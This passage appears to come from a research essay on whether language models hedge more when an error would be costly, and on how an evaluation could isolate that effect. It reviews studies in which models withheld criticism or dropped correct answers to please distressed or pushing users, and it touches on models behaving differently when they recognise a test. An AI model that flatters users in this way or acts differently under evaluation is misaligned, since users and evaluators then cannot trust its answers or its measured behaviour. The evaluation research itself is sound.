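Comparing the phrases wouldn't isolate the effect of stakes either. Every high-stakes event in the table is unwelcome and all the others are welcome, so a model that softened bad news would look like one that responded to stakes. It's also unclear which choice is cautious. A forecaster might round "likely" up to "very likely" for fear of missing a flood, or round it down for fear of a false alarm. The phrases about certainty are closer to hedges, but most models kept to middling choices such as "somewhat certain" however wide the spread was.

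A further experiment suggests that some of the effect of the setting had nothing to do with consequences. When the prompt also stated the peak and a measure of the spread, the models' scores varied less from one setting to another, although they did not improve overall. The consequences in each setting were the same as before, but the models no longer had to work out the numbers themselves, so the setting had probably been influencing how they read the estimates.

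### What "rare" means to a worried patient

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) as finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. In their account, this suggests that models respond to "emotional tone rather than underlying data". The original paper supports the finding, with a qualification, but not the interpretation.

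Jackson and colleagues wrote questions a patient might ask about ten probability words, such as "rare", "common" and "possible". They varied how severe the medical condition was and whether the patient's wording was anxious. In March 2025 they put 800 of these questions to each of four chatbots and recorded how often the reply gave no number for the word. They counted every such reply as an abstention, even if it explained "rare" at length in other words.

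| Model | No number given, all questions | Severe condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Describing serious consequences multiplied the odds that a model gave no number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. A model that normally left out the number half the time would leave it out about 76% of the time with serious consequences and about 82% with anxious wording. The margins of error overlap, so anxious wording may not have the larger effect.

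The models were therefore less likely to give a figure, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report, but they did not explain less overall. Their replies were 15% longer for severe conditions and 69% longer for anxious patients. The remark about emotional tone is the researchers' own inference, and the results are evidence against it because severity also had an effect. A question about what "rare" means also contains little data for a model to ignore.

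Of the experiments here, this one most resembles a conversation between a chatbot and a user with something at stake. Its weakness is that the researchers varied severity by changing the medical condition. People write differently about more serious illnesses, and doctors may use the same probability word for a different range of risks. The models may have been following those habits instead of responding to the stakes.

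It is also doubtful that leaving out a number protects the patient. In an earlier review that Jackson and colleagues use for comparison, people took "rare" to mean about 10% on average. European guidance on drug labels uses the word for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, so a patient without a figure may overestimate the risk a hundredfold or more. When the researchers required a number, the four chatbots did not do much better, putting "rare" at 4.2% on average. A more useful cautious reply would give the range from the guidance and say how uncertain that range is for this patient.

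### A distressed user and a costly error

Users are often anxious when the stakes are high, but the stakes depend on the consequences of an error, not on how the user feels. A parent who calmly asks about a child's Augmentin has a lot to lose from a wrong answer, while a quiz player in tears over a break-up has only one point to lose. If a model hedged to the quiz player but not to the parent, it would be responding to distress, and an evaluator who had used sad messages to represent high stakes would wrongly count this as caution about errors.

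In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) varied the user's stated mood but kept the subject of the conversation the same. They collected 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. Seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first judged each post as if a third party had written it, then replied to it as if the user had. In further runs, the prompt added that the user had recently been angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic.

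Across seven models and seven user moods, hedge terms were significantly more frequent in 35 of 49 comparisons with the replies that mentioned no mood. This is one of the few results about hedges themselves, but higher stakes don't explain it well. The four unhappy moods account for only 28 of the comparisons, so at least seven of the increases occurred when the user was joyful, content or optimistic, and a good mood doesn't make an error more serious.

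Boosters, strengthening words such as "definitely" and "clearly", also became significantly more frequent in 42 of the 49 comparisons, so the models didn't simply become less assertive. Li and colleagues describe the change from the replies that mentioned no mood as modest, though. They found more hedging when a model disagreed with a user and more boosters when it agreed or took no position. The hedges seem to have served a social purpose by making criticism easier to hear.

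The models often dropped their criticism altogether. Even with no mood mentioned, they withheld between 28% (Claude) and 46% (Llama) of their critical judgments of people's behaviour once the person was the user. Mentioning a mood raised these figures by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. On the unpopular opinions, models rarely switched from disagreeing to agreeing, and more often stopped taking a position. When the user was distressed, the rate at which GPT-4o took no position instead of disagreeing rose by 58 percentage points.

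Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, which means adjusting what one says to please the listener at the expense of what one actually thinks. Hedging and withheld criticism can both come from reluctance to upset someone. A model may soften a judgment ("You might perhaps have told the judge") or avoid it ("that must have been intense"), but neither response shows the user how likely the judgment is to be right.

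One of the posts shows that this behaviour is very different from caution about consequences. The writer served on a jury, recognised the defendant as someone from college who "used to be a huge jerk", kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. The man is now serving 18 years. When a model judged the post as someone else's, it called this highly unethical and possibly illegal. When it was told that the user had been feeling sad, it said that the user's feelings were understandable. The prison sentence was the same in both cases, so a model weighing the consequences would have had no reason to drop its criticism because the user was sad.

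The effect also depended on where the user's mood was mentioned. Claude changed little when the system prompt (background instructions) described the user's feelings, but it withheld judgment 16 percentage points more often when the user had mentioned being distressed earlier in the conversation. A worried parent is more likely to reveal their feelings in conversation than through a system prompt.

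### When the user wants a recommendation

People who face a serious decision also tend to ask for different things. They may ask what to do, or ask for help persuading others, and those requests may lead a model to hedge less.

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Okumura gave four models six pieces of evidence about companies adopting AI, such as labour costs that were 15% lower in firms that had adopted it. None of the evidence was enough to show that AI had caused the difference. Okumura requested an academic examination of the data in one prompt and management advice in the other. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, for example that larger firms both adopt AI and find it easier to cut costs. Vague reservations such as "please consider carefully" didn't count.

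Between 92% and 100% of each model's academic replies were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of its management advice. More depends on a company's decision than on an academic exercise, so the models were less cautious where the stakes were plausibly higher. However, Okumura didn't vary the stakes as such, and used an academic prompt with an instruction to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", which is what the replies were scored on.

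The differences among the six management prompts, all of which concerned business decisions, are more informative. One prompt asked how the company should judge the matter, and 34 of 40 replies to it were cautious. The other five asked for something like a proposal or a way to explain the plan to colleagues, and only 1 of 200 replies was cautious. Each prompt came with its own evidence, so the request may not explain the whole difference. The models could also identify the problem when asked. When Okumura told them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, they added a specific alternative explanation to between 71% and 100% of the replies that had lacked one.

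The same could happen with the Augmentin. "How long does it keep?" asks for a fact, while "Can I give her this tonight?" asks for a decision. If the parent got a flatter answer than the quiz player, it might be because the parent asked for a decision, not because the model ignored the risk to the child.

The way a prompt states a risk can change the advice a model gives. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal rights. They worded the same probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss, just as a 90% chance of recovery is also a 10% chance of no recovery. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4% of the groups of matching prompts. Most of these changes involved an uncertain recommendation, and few were direct reversals. The stakes were the same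 in both wordings, so when a prompt raises the stakes by mentioning harm, a change in hedging might come from the mention of harm rather than the higher stakes.

### Why a disclaimer does not work as a hedge

A chatbot may also respond to a medical question with a standard disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor, so please consult a professional." Like advice to check the label, this doesn't make the accompanying claim any more tentative, though a careless count might include it as a hedge.

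Nor does it give the reader a reason to be less confident in the claim, if the chatbot adds it to right and wrong answers equally often. Let D stand for the presence of the disclaimer. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability,

P(right | D) = P(D | right) P(right) / [P(D | right) P(right) + P(D | wrong) P(wrong)].

If a model adds a disclaimer to right and wrong answers equally often, the disclaimer should not change a reader's confidence that an answer is right. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's medical answers are right, and it adds a disclaimer to 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. An answer with a disclaimer then has a 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 80% chance of being right, the same as for the chatbot's medical answers overall.

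A hedge helps the reader judge whether an answer is right if the chatbot hedges more when it is unsure. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time and says "probably" in 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. An answer containing "probably" is then right with a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%. A disclaimer could carry the same information if the chatbot used it mainly when it was unsure, but not if it appears because the subject is medical, in which case the quiz player would see it as well as the parent.

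*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) similarly gives its lowest score to false certainty about an ambiguous case and its second-lowest to generic hedging, such as "please consult a doctor." To score well, a reply must separate what is established from what is uncertain or missing. For the Augmentin, it could say that the answer depends on the exact product and that the pharmacy's label gives the date.

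Readers may be hard to influence on medical subjects. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people trusted medical answers less than answers about mathematics or gardening, and indicators of the chatbot's confidence also seemed to have less effect when the subject was medical. The experiment did not test disclaimers, but if an indicator about a particular answer has little effect, a disclaimer attached to every medical answer is unlikely to have more.

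A disclaimer can still prevent harm if the parent follows it and asks a pharmacist, who may catch a wrong answer.

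## How can a test isolate the effect of stakes from other pressures?

A parent asking about a child's medicine may also be in a hurry, doubt the first answer, mention being a nurse or demand a plain yes or no. Each of these can change how a model words its reply, and not always in the same direction. If they vary along with the stakes, researchers may mistake their effects for an effect of the stakes, or miss a real one.

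### Demands for a straight answer

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's study posted on the forum LessWrong, measured how much a demand for directness reduces hedging. The student put 100 questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half were factual (who wrote *Hamlet*) and half were matters of opinion (whether remote work is better than office work). Each model received every question three times, once with an invitation to add caveats, once with nothing added, and once with the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini scored the 900 replies from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (avoids commitment).

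| Question type | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The score on opinion questions fell sharply, from 2.38 when the prompt invited hedging to 0.43 when it demanded none, but the demand accounts for only part of that gap. Compared with the plain question, the demand lowered the score by 1.16 and the invitation raised it by 0.79. The student presents the demand as a matter of tone, but "no maybes, no qualifiers" is an instruction about wording, so much of the result may be models following that instruction. A parent who wrote "I have to decide tonight" might get a flatter answer too, but the study did not test that.

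Answers to the factual questions contained almost no hedging, so the demand could not reduce it much. Hedging could still increase, since inviting caveats raised the hedging score from 0.07 to 0.81.

The study used only small models and collected one reply per model for each version of a question. A person rescored 100 of the replies, matching the judge's score exactly on 67 and coming within one point on 92. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain a drop of nearly two points, but they could easily hide a smaller effect of stakes.

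Urgency can make replies shorter even when the user doesn't ask for directness. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 2,017 questions, each in a normal version and an urgent one with an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The models answered the urgent versions more briefly and largely kept their accuracy. The study did not measure hedging, but shorter answers leave less room for it. A parent in a hurry might therefore get a flatter reply than a quiz player with time to spare, even from a model that becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

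### Disagreement and counterarguments

People with something to lose often question the answer they get, as DeRose's wife did when she pointed out that banks change their hours. Disagreement can change how sure a model is as well as how it words its answer, and sometimes it should, because an objection may be evidence.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether models adjust by the right amount. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then read advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and chose again. Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer is ten days rather than 14, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says 14. The model's confidence in ten days should fall to

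(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. A drop that large would reduce the confidence of the model in the example to about 37%, and it would switch to 14 days. Agreeing advice had roughly the right effect. Gemma even gave weight to an adviser who was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing between two options. It usually switched to that adviser's answer unless it had been at least 77% sure of its own.

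Gemma switched its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when its first answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. An evaluator should therefore ask on behalf of the quiz player and the parent in separate conversations, because the model's first reply would otherwise influence its second.

Unlike advice, which states a conclusion, a counterargument gives reasons for one. In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. When a model had answered a question correctly, the researchers showed it one of these arguments and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

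The researchers left out phrases such as "I think you're wrong" to test the argument without social pressure. Some pressure may remain, because asking the question again with a case for another option still suggests that the first answer was wrong.

Some prompts question whether the model can know anything at all. One in Au and Noronha's *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that a model's commitment to avoiding harm is only a story constructed after the fact. Across 90 prompts of this kind, the share of replies that at least partly gave up the model's position ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super to 86.7% for Ministral 8B. Most of these retreats were partial, and even Ministral gave up its position entirely in only 12.2% of replies.

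Partial retreats are hard to score. In 77.6% of 152 cases, the judge agreed with a human annotator on whether the model had held its position, and two humans agreed in 70% of the 30 cases they both scored. A study of hedging requires much the same distinction between a model that keeps its claim and one that softens it.

A model may change its answer when challenged because it was already unsure or because it defers to the user. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* by sampling 50 or 100 answers to each question before challenging the model with a randomly chosen wrong option. On economics questions, seven models switched to that option 10.1% of the time on average when their earlier samples had all agreed, and 37.6% of the time when they had not. On medical diagnosis, the rates were 29.0% and 39.6%.

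The method Guo and colleagues use to study sycophancy would also work for stakes. An evaluator can measure how sure the model is, then check whether the stakes change its wording by more than its uncertainty would explain. Guo and colleagues call it pure sycophancy when a model switches its answer after all its samples agreed. This is slightly too strong, because a model with a 1% chance of choosing a different answer each time still has about a 37% chance of giving the same answer 100 times in a row.

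### Who is asking

A message about serious consequences often reveals something about its writer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five openly available models 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. They asked each question both without introducing the user and with the user introduced as a patient, a physician or a researcher. The models included a safety caveat in 90.8% of replies to the anonymous user, 99.2% to the patient, 94.4% to the physician and 89.6% to the researcher.

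The patient's introduction was "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this," even when the question was about ladders or grease fires. Mentioning a new prescription could prompt a caveat by itself, so Sadi and colleagues decline to treat the models' apparently greater protectiveness toward patients as an effect of being a patient. A safety caveat is also not a hedge, since "never mix them, and open a window" gives safety advice without expressing any doubt.

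Their other result on identity matters more for counting hedges. On 50 medical questions, replies averaged 188 words for the anonymous user and 259 to 268 words for each of the other users. Longer replies have more room for hedges, so a parent who says who she is might get more of them than an anonymous quiz player, regardless of the stakes. Both versions of a test message should therefore describe the user the same way.

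How firmly a message is worded can matter as much as who wrote it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested one model's resistance to a note favouring a wrong answer. The model's error rate was 0.9% without a note and 6.6% with a hedged note from another participant, placed after the answer options. It rose to 49.9% with an assertive note from the session's organiser in the same place, and to 90.0% when the organiser's note came before the question and gave a false reason. Unlike these notes, a stakes frame does not argue for an answer, but the safe course is still to keep the frame's speaker, firmness of language and position the same across conditions.

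### Signs that the model is being tested

A quiz resembles an exam, and a dramatic message about a sick child may resemble a safety test. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of test-like prompts on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. On arithmetic problems, exam-like prompts that asked the model to show its working made its reasoning about 300 to 360 characters longer, with small and uneven gains in accuracy.

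The same researchers also varied whether the prompt praised caution or confidence. On the same problems, the model hedged in 7 of 48 replies when the prompt praised caution and in 2 of 48 when it praised confidence. It made four confident errors in the first case and eight in the second. Counts this small could differ by chance, but they suggest how a remark about caution might affect wording when nothing depends on the answer.

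An evaluator can check whether a model mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that reads the reply and any visible reasoning, then scores them from 0, for no sign that the model recognises a test, to 3, for a model that changes its answer because of one. The paper treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, since a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Removing the replies that mention a test can miss others affected by those signs, so the high-stakes and low-stakes versions of a message need to look equally like a test.

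Exam-like formatting and exam-like purpose usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies them independently by rewriting ordinary users' requests in a strict benchmark format and including test material in conversational form. A test of stakes can likewise vary urgency independently of the stakes.

### Choosing the questions

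The test should use questions that are moderately difficult for the model. If the questions are too easy, even a model that responds perfectly to stakes will seem unaffected by them.

The illustrative payoffs used earlier for hedging show why. A correct answer was worth 1 point if flat and 0.6 if hedged, while a wrong one cost L points if flat and 0.4L if hedged. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, a flat answer is better than a hedged one when

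p − L(1 − p) > 0.6p − 0.4L(1 − p),

which simplifies to

p > 1.5L / (1 + 1.5L).

At L = 1, the model should answer flatly only if it is more than 60% sure. At L = 9, it should do so only if it is more than 93% sure. Raising the stakes from L = 1 to L = 9 should therefore change its wording only on questions where its confidence is between 60% and 93%. The table shows what a model that followed this rule exactly would do.

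| Questions in the test | Flat answers at L = 1 | Flat answers at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy (98% sure) | 100 | 100 |
| 80 easy, 20 middling (80% sure) | 100 | 80 |
| 100 middling | 100 | 0 |
| 100 hard (40% sure) | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who used only the easy questions would conclude that the model ignores stakes. The Augmentin question might be too easy for a leading model, which could answer "ten days" every time. The question would then be useful as a check, alongside questions about less familiar medicines with equally clear labels.

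The evaluator should choose questions separately for each model, using its repeated answers to a prompt that doesn't mention consequences. The main test then needs new samples, because with only 20 answers per question, some questions will get middling scores by luck, and those scores will tend to move towards their true values in the next round.

### Writing the frames

An experiment on stakes would work better with two messages that describe the same person doing the same job, so that only the result of a mistake changes. The quiz player and the parent would make a poor pair because one message mentions a game and the other a family, and the parent might also seem worried.

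Suppose every message begins "I'm labelling a bottle of Augmentin suspension" and ends "How many days does it keep in the refrigerator after mixing?" The evaluator puts one of three 17-word frames between these sentences.

| Frame | Text |
|---|---|
| Low stakes | "If my number of days is wrong, a colleague will be printing the label again tomorrow morning." |
| High stakes | "If my number of days is wrong, a child will be taking medicine that no longer works." |
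| Serious but irrelevant | "Years ago a child was taking medicine that no longer worked. If I'm wrong, I'll reprint this." |

The irrelevant frame mentions the same harm as the high-stakes one, but the harm doesn't depend on the answer. If the model hedges more only in the high-stakes frame, it is probably responding to the harm an error could cause. If it hedges just as much in the irrelevant frame, merely mentioning a harm, such as a child's illness, is enough to make it cautious.

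The frames also need to match in tone. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows how to control wording closely, although it varied the tone of explanations that people read. It made hedged explanations confident by replacing words such as "might" with words such as "definitely", and checked that this had not changed their length. An evaluator could compare frames in the same way for length, exclamation marks and emotional words.

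An instruction such as "be careful" can create an apparent effect of stakes. It's easy to include one by accident, because "so please be careful" sounds more natural after a remark about a child than after one about reprinting a label. Suppose a model answers flatly 80% of the time in the low-stakes frame and 55% of the time in a high-stakes frame that ends with those words. If adding them to the low-stakes frame also lowers the rate to 55%, the instruction explains the whole 25-point difference. The evaluator can leave the instruction out of every frame or include it in all of them.

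Two checks show whether the frames work as intended. In separate conversations, the evaluator can ask the model how serious a mistake would be in each case. If it rates a wrong label on any medicine bottle as dangerous, the low-stakes frame has failed, and similarly worded answers under the two frames would be little evidence about the effect of stakes. The evaluator should also compare the answers given under each frame. "Medicine that no longer works" might suggest a short storage life. If the model then gave seven days as its answer more often, it would be treating the frame as evidence about storage life.

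### Separating urgency from stakes

To find out whether urgency changes the result, the evaluator combines each frame with a sentence about time, such as "I need this within a minute" or "I need this by next week". Suppose these are the percentages of flat answers:

| | No hurry | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 70 | 85 |
| High stakes | 50 | 65 |

Raising the stakes lowers the rate by 20 points in both columns, and urgency raises it by 15 points in both rows. An evaluator who compared only a relaxed low-stakes message with an urgent high-stakes one would see a fall from 70% to 65% and might dismiss it as noise. With all four combinations, the evaluator can also see whether stakes matter less when the user is in a hurry, which would be dangerous in an emergency. A similar design can test demands for directness, disagreement or the user's stated profession in place of urgency.

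### Paraphrasing and sampling

With only one wording of each frame, an evaluator couldn't tell an effect of stakes from an effect of the word "child". The evaluator should therefore write perhaps eight versions, changing the job, the person at risk and the phrasing, and prepare each version in all three frames. An effect of stakes should persist when the prompts are paraphrased and be larger than the ordinary variation between repeated replies. Zhang and colleagues found that both were true of the effect on advice when they described the same probability as a gain or a loss.

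Every reply should come from a new conversation, with the model settings unchanged. With 60 questions, three frames, two levels of urgency, eight paraphrases and ten samples of each combination, a full test would need

60 × 3 × 2 × 8 × 10 = 28,800 replies.

Sampling each question more times can't make up for having too few questions. Suppose the true effect of stakes varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 60 questions, the average effect has a standard error of at least 25/√60, or about 3.2 points, however many times the evaluator repeats each question. A small effect would also be hard to detect because models hedge so little by default. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, which included factual questions with no mention of stakes, the models hedged in 11.1% of their correct answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones.

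The evaluator still needs an estimate of internal confidence, which can come from agreement among the sampled answers. It shouldn't come from asking for a number in the same reply. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models became easier to persuade when asked for a confidence score with each answer. Stated confidence also varied with the wording of the request, though less in larger models, according to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026).

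### Hiding the frame from the judge

A judge who knows that a child is at risk may read caution into an ordinary sentence, so the judge should see the question and the reply but not the frame. A reply such as "Since a child will be taking it, ten days" also reveals the frame, so the evaluator should replace such remarks with a neutral marker. Sadi and colleagues hid the condition labels from their raters but could not hide the difference they were testing, because it was in the wording of the questions.

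The judge needs to see the whole reply, because a model can state a claim flatly and then withdraw it. *Demands Are All You Need* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when told to give a straight answer on whether eating meat is ethical, said no and then called its own answer misleading. A judge who saw only the opening sentence would have scored the reply as a flat assertion.

Judges can agree with each other and still misapply the categories. The two raters in *Wrong with Confidence* agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both scored for correctness, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers when the scoring rules counted them as abstentions. The researchers later changed 247 labels. This mistake would especially affect a test of stakes if serious consequences made models ask more questions, so the evaluator should read a sample of replies in every category before analysing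 the results.

### The regression

Logistic regression can estimate the effect of stakes at each level of confidence. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For each reply, let P be the probability that it is flat. The model is

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁C + β₂S + β₃(C × S) + u + w.

S is 0 for low stakes and 1 for high stakes. C is internal confidence in steps of 10 percentage points from 80%, so it is 1 at 90% and −2 at 60%. The term u lets each question have its own tendency towards flat answers, and w does the same for each paraphrase.

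- β₀ is the log-odds of a flat answer when the stakes are low and the model is 80% sure, for a typical question and paraphrase.
- β₁ is how much the log-odds rise with each extra 10 points of confidence when the stakes are low. If it is near zero, the model's wording has little to do with how sure it is.
- β₂ is the effect of raising the stakes when the model is 80% sure. A negative value means fewer flat answers.
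- β₃ is how much high stakes change the link between confidence and wording. If it is positive, confidence matters more when the stakes are high, so the model becomes more cautious mainly where it is unsure.

Suppose the estimates are β₀ = 1.5, β₁ = 0.8, β₂ = −1.2 and β₃ = 0.3. For a typical question and paraphrase, they predict these percentages of flat answers:

| Internal confidence | Low stakes | High stakes |
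|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 13 |
| 80% | 82 | 57 |
| 95% | 94 | 88 |

An evaluator can also use these figures to calculate an assertion threshold, defined as the confidence at which half the replies are flat. It is about 61% at low stakes and 77% at high stakes. If a model became more cautious by the same amount at every level of confidence, β₂ would instead be negative and β₃ would be near zero.

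The regression needs separate terms for the serious but irrelevant frame and for urgency. It should also let the effect of stakes vary between questions and between paraphrases. Otherwise, thousands of replies to the same 60 questions would count as stronger evidence than they are.

The meaning of β₂ depends on how the evaluator measures C. If confidence is measured separately in each frame, β₂ describes how wording changes with stakes when the model is equally sure. If confidence is measured with a neutral prompt, β₂ also includes any change in wording that happens because the stakes made the model less sure. The neutral-prompt measure is useful for predicting what users will see, but the per-frame measure is closer to the question of whether stakes affect assertion. The per-frame measure needs many samples, because controlling for a noisy measure of confidence removes only part of the effect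 of a real drop in confidence, and the rest is included in β₂.

Refusals need a separate analysis. The regression counts both hedged replies and refusals as "not flat", so it can't show which increased. Leaving out the refusals would be misleading. If higher stakes led a model to decline the questions it was least sure about, the remaining answers would be flatter on average, and the model could appear bolder even though it had become more cautious.

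The results should include predicted percentages as well as coefficients, because a coefficient can make an effect look larger than it is. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions, the error rate among answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. That rise means the odds of an error were 1.69 times as high, but a regression that allowed for differences between questions gave a ratio of 4.12. Both figures are correct, but the larger one describes the change for a given question. The questions varied so much in difficulty that the models were almost always right or almost always wrong on many of them, so even a fourfold change in the odds hardly altered the number of errors.

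## How can a stable disposition be told from situational confidence?

Suppose a regression of this kind puts a model's assertion threshold at 61% when the stakes are low and 77% when they are high. An evaluator who thinks the threshold has to stay the same might call the model's confidence situational, while one who thinks only the policy has to stay the same might call its disposition stable, because the model may be applying one policy to everybody.

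### Rate, threshold and rule

A model has a constant rate if it gives flat answers equally often in every situation, and a constant threshold if it needs the same confidence for a flat answer in every situation. It has a constant rule if its confidence and the stakes determine its wording in the same way everywhere. Under a constant rule, the threshold may rise with the stakes, but it must rise by the same amount for equally serious mistakes, whether in a medicine label or a car repair.

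Three invented models illustrate the difference. Each answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. On the easy questions, each model is 95% sure of 70 answers, 85% sure of 20 and 50% sure of 10. On the hard questions, the same confidence levels apply to 20, 30 and 50 answers. The random hedger gives 80% of its answers flatly, chosen at random. The fixed-threshold model answers flatly when it is at least 80% sure. The stakes-sensitive model needs to be at least 60% sure at low stakes and 93% sure at high stakes, the thresholds derived from the illustrative payoffs for hedging. The table gives the number of flat answers per 100 questions.

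| Model | Easy, low stakes | Easy, high stakes | Hard, low stakes | Hard, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hedger | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Fixed threshold | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Stakes-sensitive | 90 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

Only the random hedger has a constant rate, and its wording is the least useful of the three. Among the hard questions, it flatly answers about 40 of the 50 where it is only 50% sure. A constant rate may therefore show only that a model's wording doesn't depend on its uncertainty. Models that rarely hedge by default will also look steady by this measure.

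The fixed-threshold model drops from 90 flat answers to 50 when the questions get harder, as it should. The stakes-sensitive model's rate and threshold both vary, but one rule explains all four of its figures. The fixed-threshold model also follows a constant rule, which ignores the stakes. Stability doesn't show which rule is better, and people who think a speaker should report her confidence and leave the consequences to the listener would prefer the fixed-threshold model's.

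Counting the stakes-sensitive model as stable risks making "stable" meaningless, because with enough inputs any behaviour follows some rule. A model that hedges to worried users and not to calm ones follows a rule with mood as an input. Two restrictions prevent this. First, the inputs have to bear on whether a flat answer is wise. The model's confidence and the penalty for an error qualify, but the user's mood alone does not. Second, the rule has to predict the model's behaviour in situations that the evaluator didn't use to work out the rule. For example, the payoffs that give thresholds of 60% when an error loses 1 point and 93% when it loses 9 imply a threshold of 86% when it loses 4. A measured threshold near 86% would support the rule, and one of 65% would count against it.

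In ordinary conversation, where errors lose no points, the evaluator can use the severity ratings already used to check the frames. A model with a stable disposition should apply about the same threshold to two mistakes it rates as equally serious, whether they concern an antibiotic or a wheel nut.

### When flat answers fall from 80 to 50

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions in the matched frames described earlier. The model gives 80 flat answers when the stakes are low and 50 when they are high. In the low-stakes frame, its confidence is 95% for 50 answers, 80% for 30 and 55% for 20. The 80 flat answers are those with at least 80% confidence.

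If the model's internal confidence is the same in both frames, only the wording has changed. (In RiskEval, stated confidence likewise hardly moved as the penalty rose.) The evaluator should then check which 30 answers the model no longer states flatly. If they are the 30 it was 80% sure of, its threshold for answering flatly has moved from somewhere between 55% and 80% to somewhere between 80% and 95%, as it would under a rule that accounts for stakes. But if 31 of the 50 answers it was most sure of and 19 of the next 30 are still flat, the model has hedged three in eight of its flat answers regardless of how sure it was, and the parent who reads "probably" learns little about whether the answer is right.

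If the model's confidence fell, its threshold for answering flatly may not have changed. Suppose agreement among its repeated answers to those 30 questions went down from 80% to 55% when the prompt mentioned a child. With a constant threshold of 70%, the model would give 80 flat answers before and 50 after. Its policy about wording would be stable, but its confidence would be situational, since a child's illness is no evidence about how long a medicine keeps. Lower confidence and a higher threshold can also both contribute to the drop. If confidence had fallen below 70% on only 10 of the questions, the model would still give 70 flat answers with a constant threshold, and a rise in the threshold would have to explain the remaining drop of 20.

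Suppose instead that confidence is unchanged but the serious, irrelevant frame also brings flat answers down to 50. The experiment then provides no evidence that the model takes the consequences of an error into account. The evaluator needs many answers before calling the two drops equal. With 100 independent answers per frame, the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 50% is about 14 points, so the irrelevant frame might produce only about half the drop.

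The table extends this to other patterns. It assumes that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard to reveal a change.

| Flat answers when stakes rise | Internal confidence | Irrelevant serious frame | What the evaluator may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change; more common when the model is surer | No change | No effect | The threshold is constant across these frames |
| No change; unrelated to how sure the model is | No change | No effect | The wording ignores the model's uncertainty |
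| Fall, mostly among less sure answers | No change | No effect | The threshold rose with the stakes in this situation |
| Fall by a similar share however sure the model is | No change | No effect | High stakes add hedges that say little about confidence |
| Fall | Falls enough to explain it | No effect | The threshold is constant and the confidence is situational |
| Fall | No change | Same fall | The model reacts to a mention of harm |
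| Rise | No change | No effect | High stakes make the wording firmer |
| Fall in some situations but not in others just as serious | No change | No effect | No rule based on the stakes alone explains the wording |

Only the last row involves more than one situation, so the other rows can show at most how a model behaves when someone is labelling a bottle of medicine.

### How many situations make a trait

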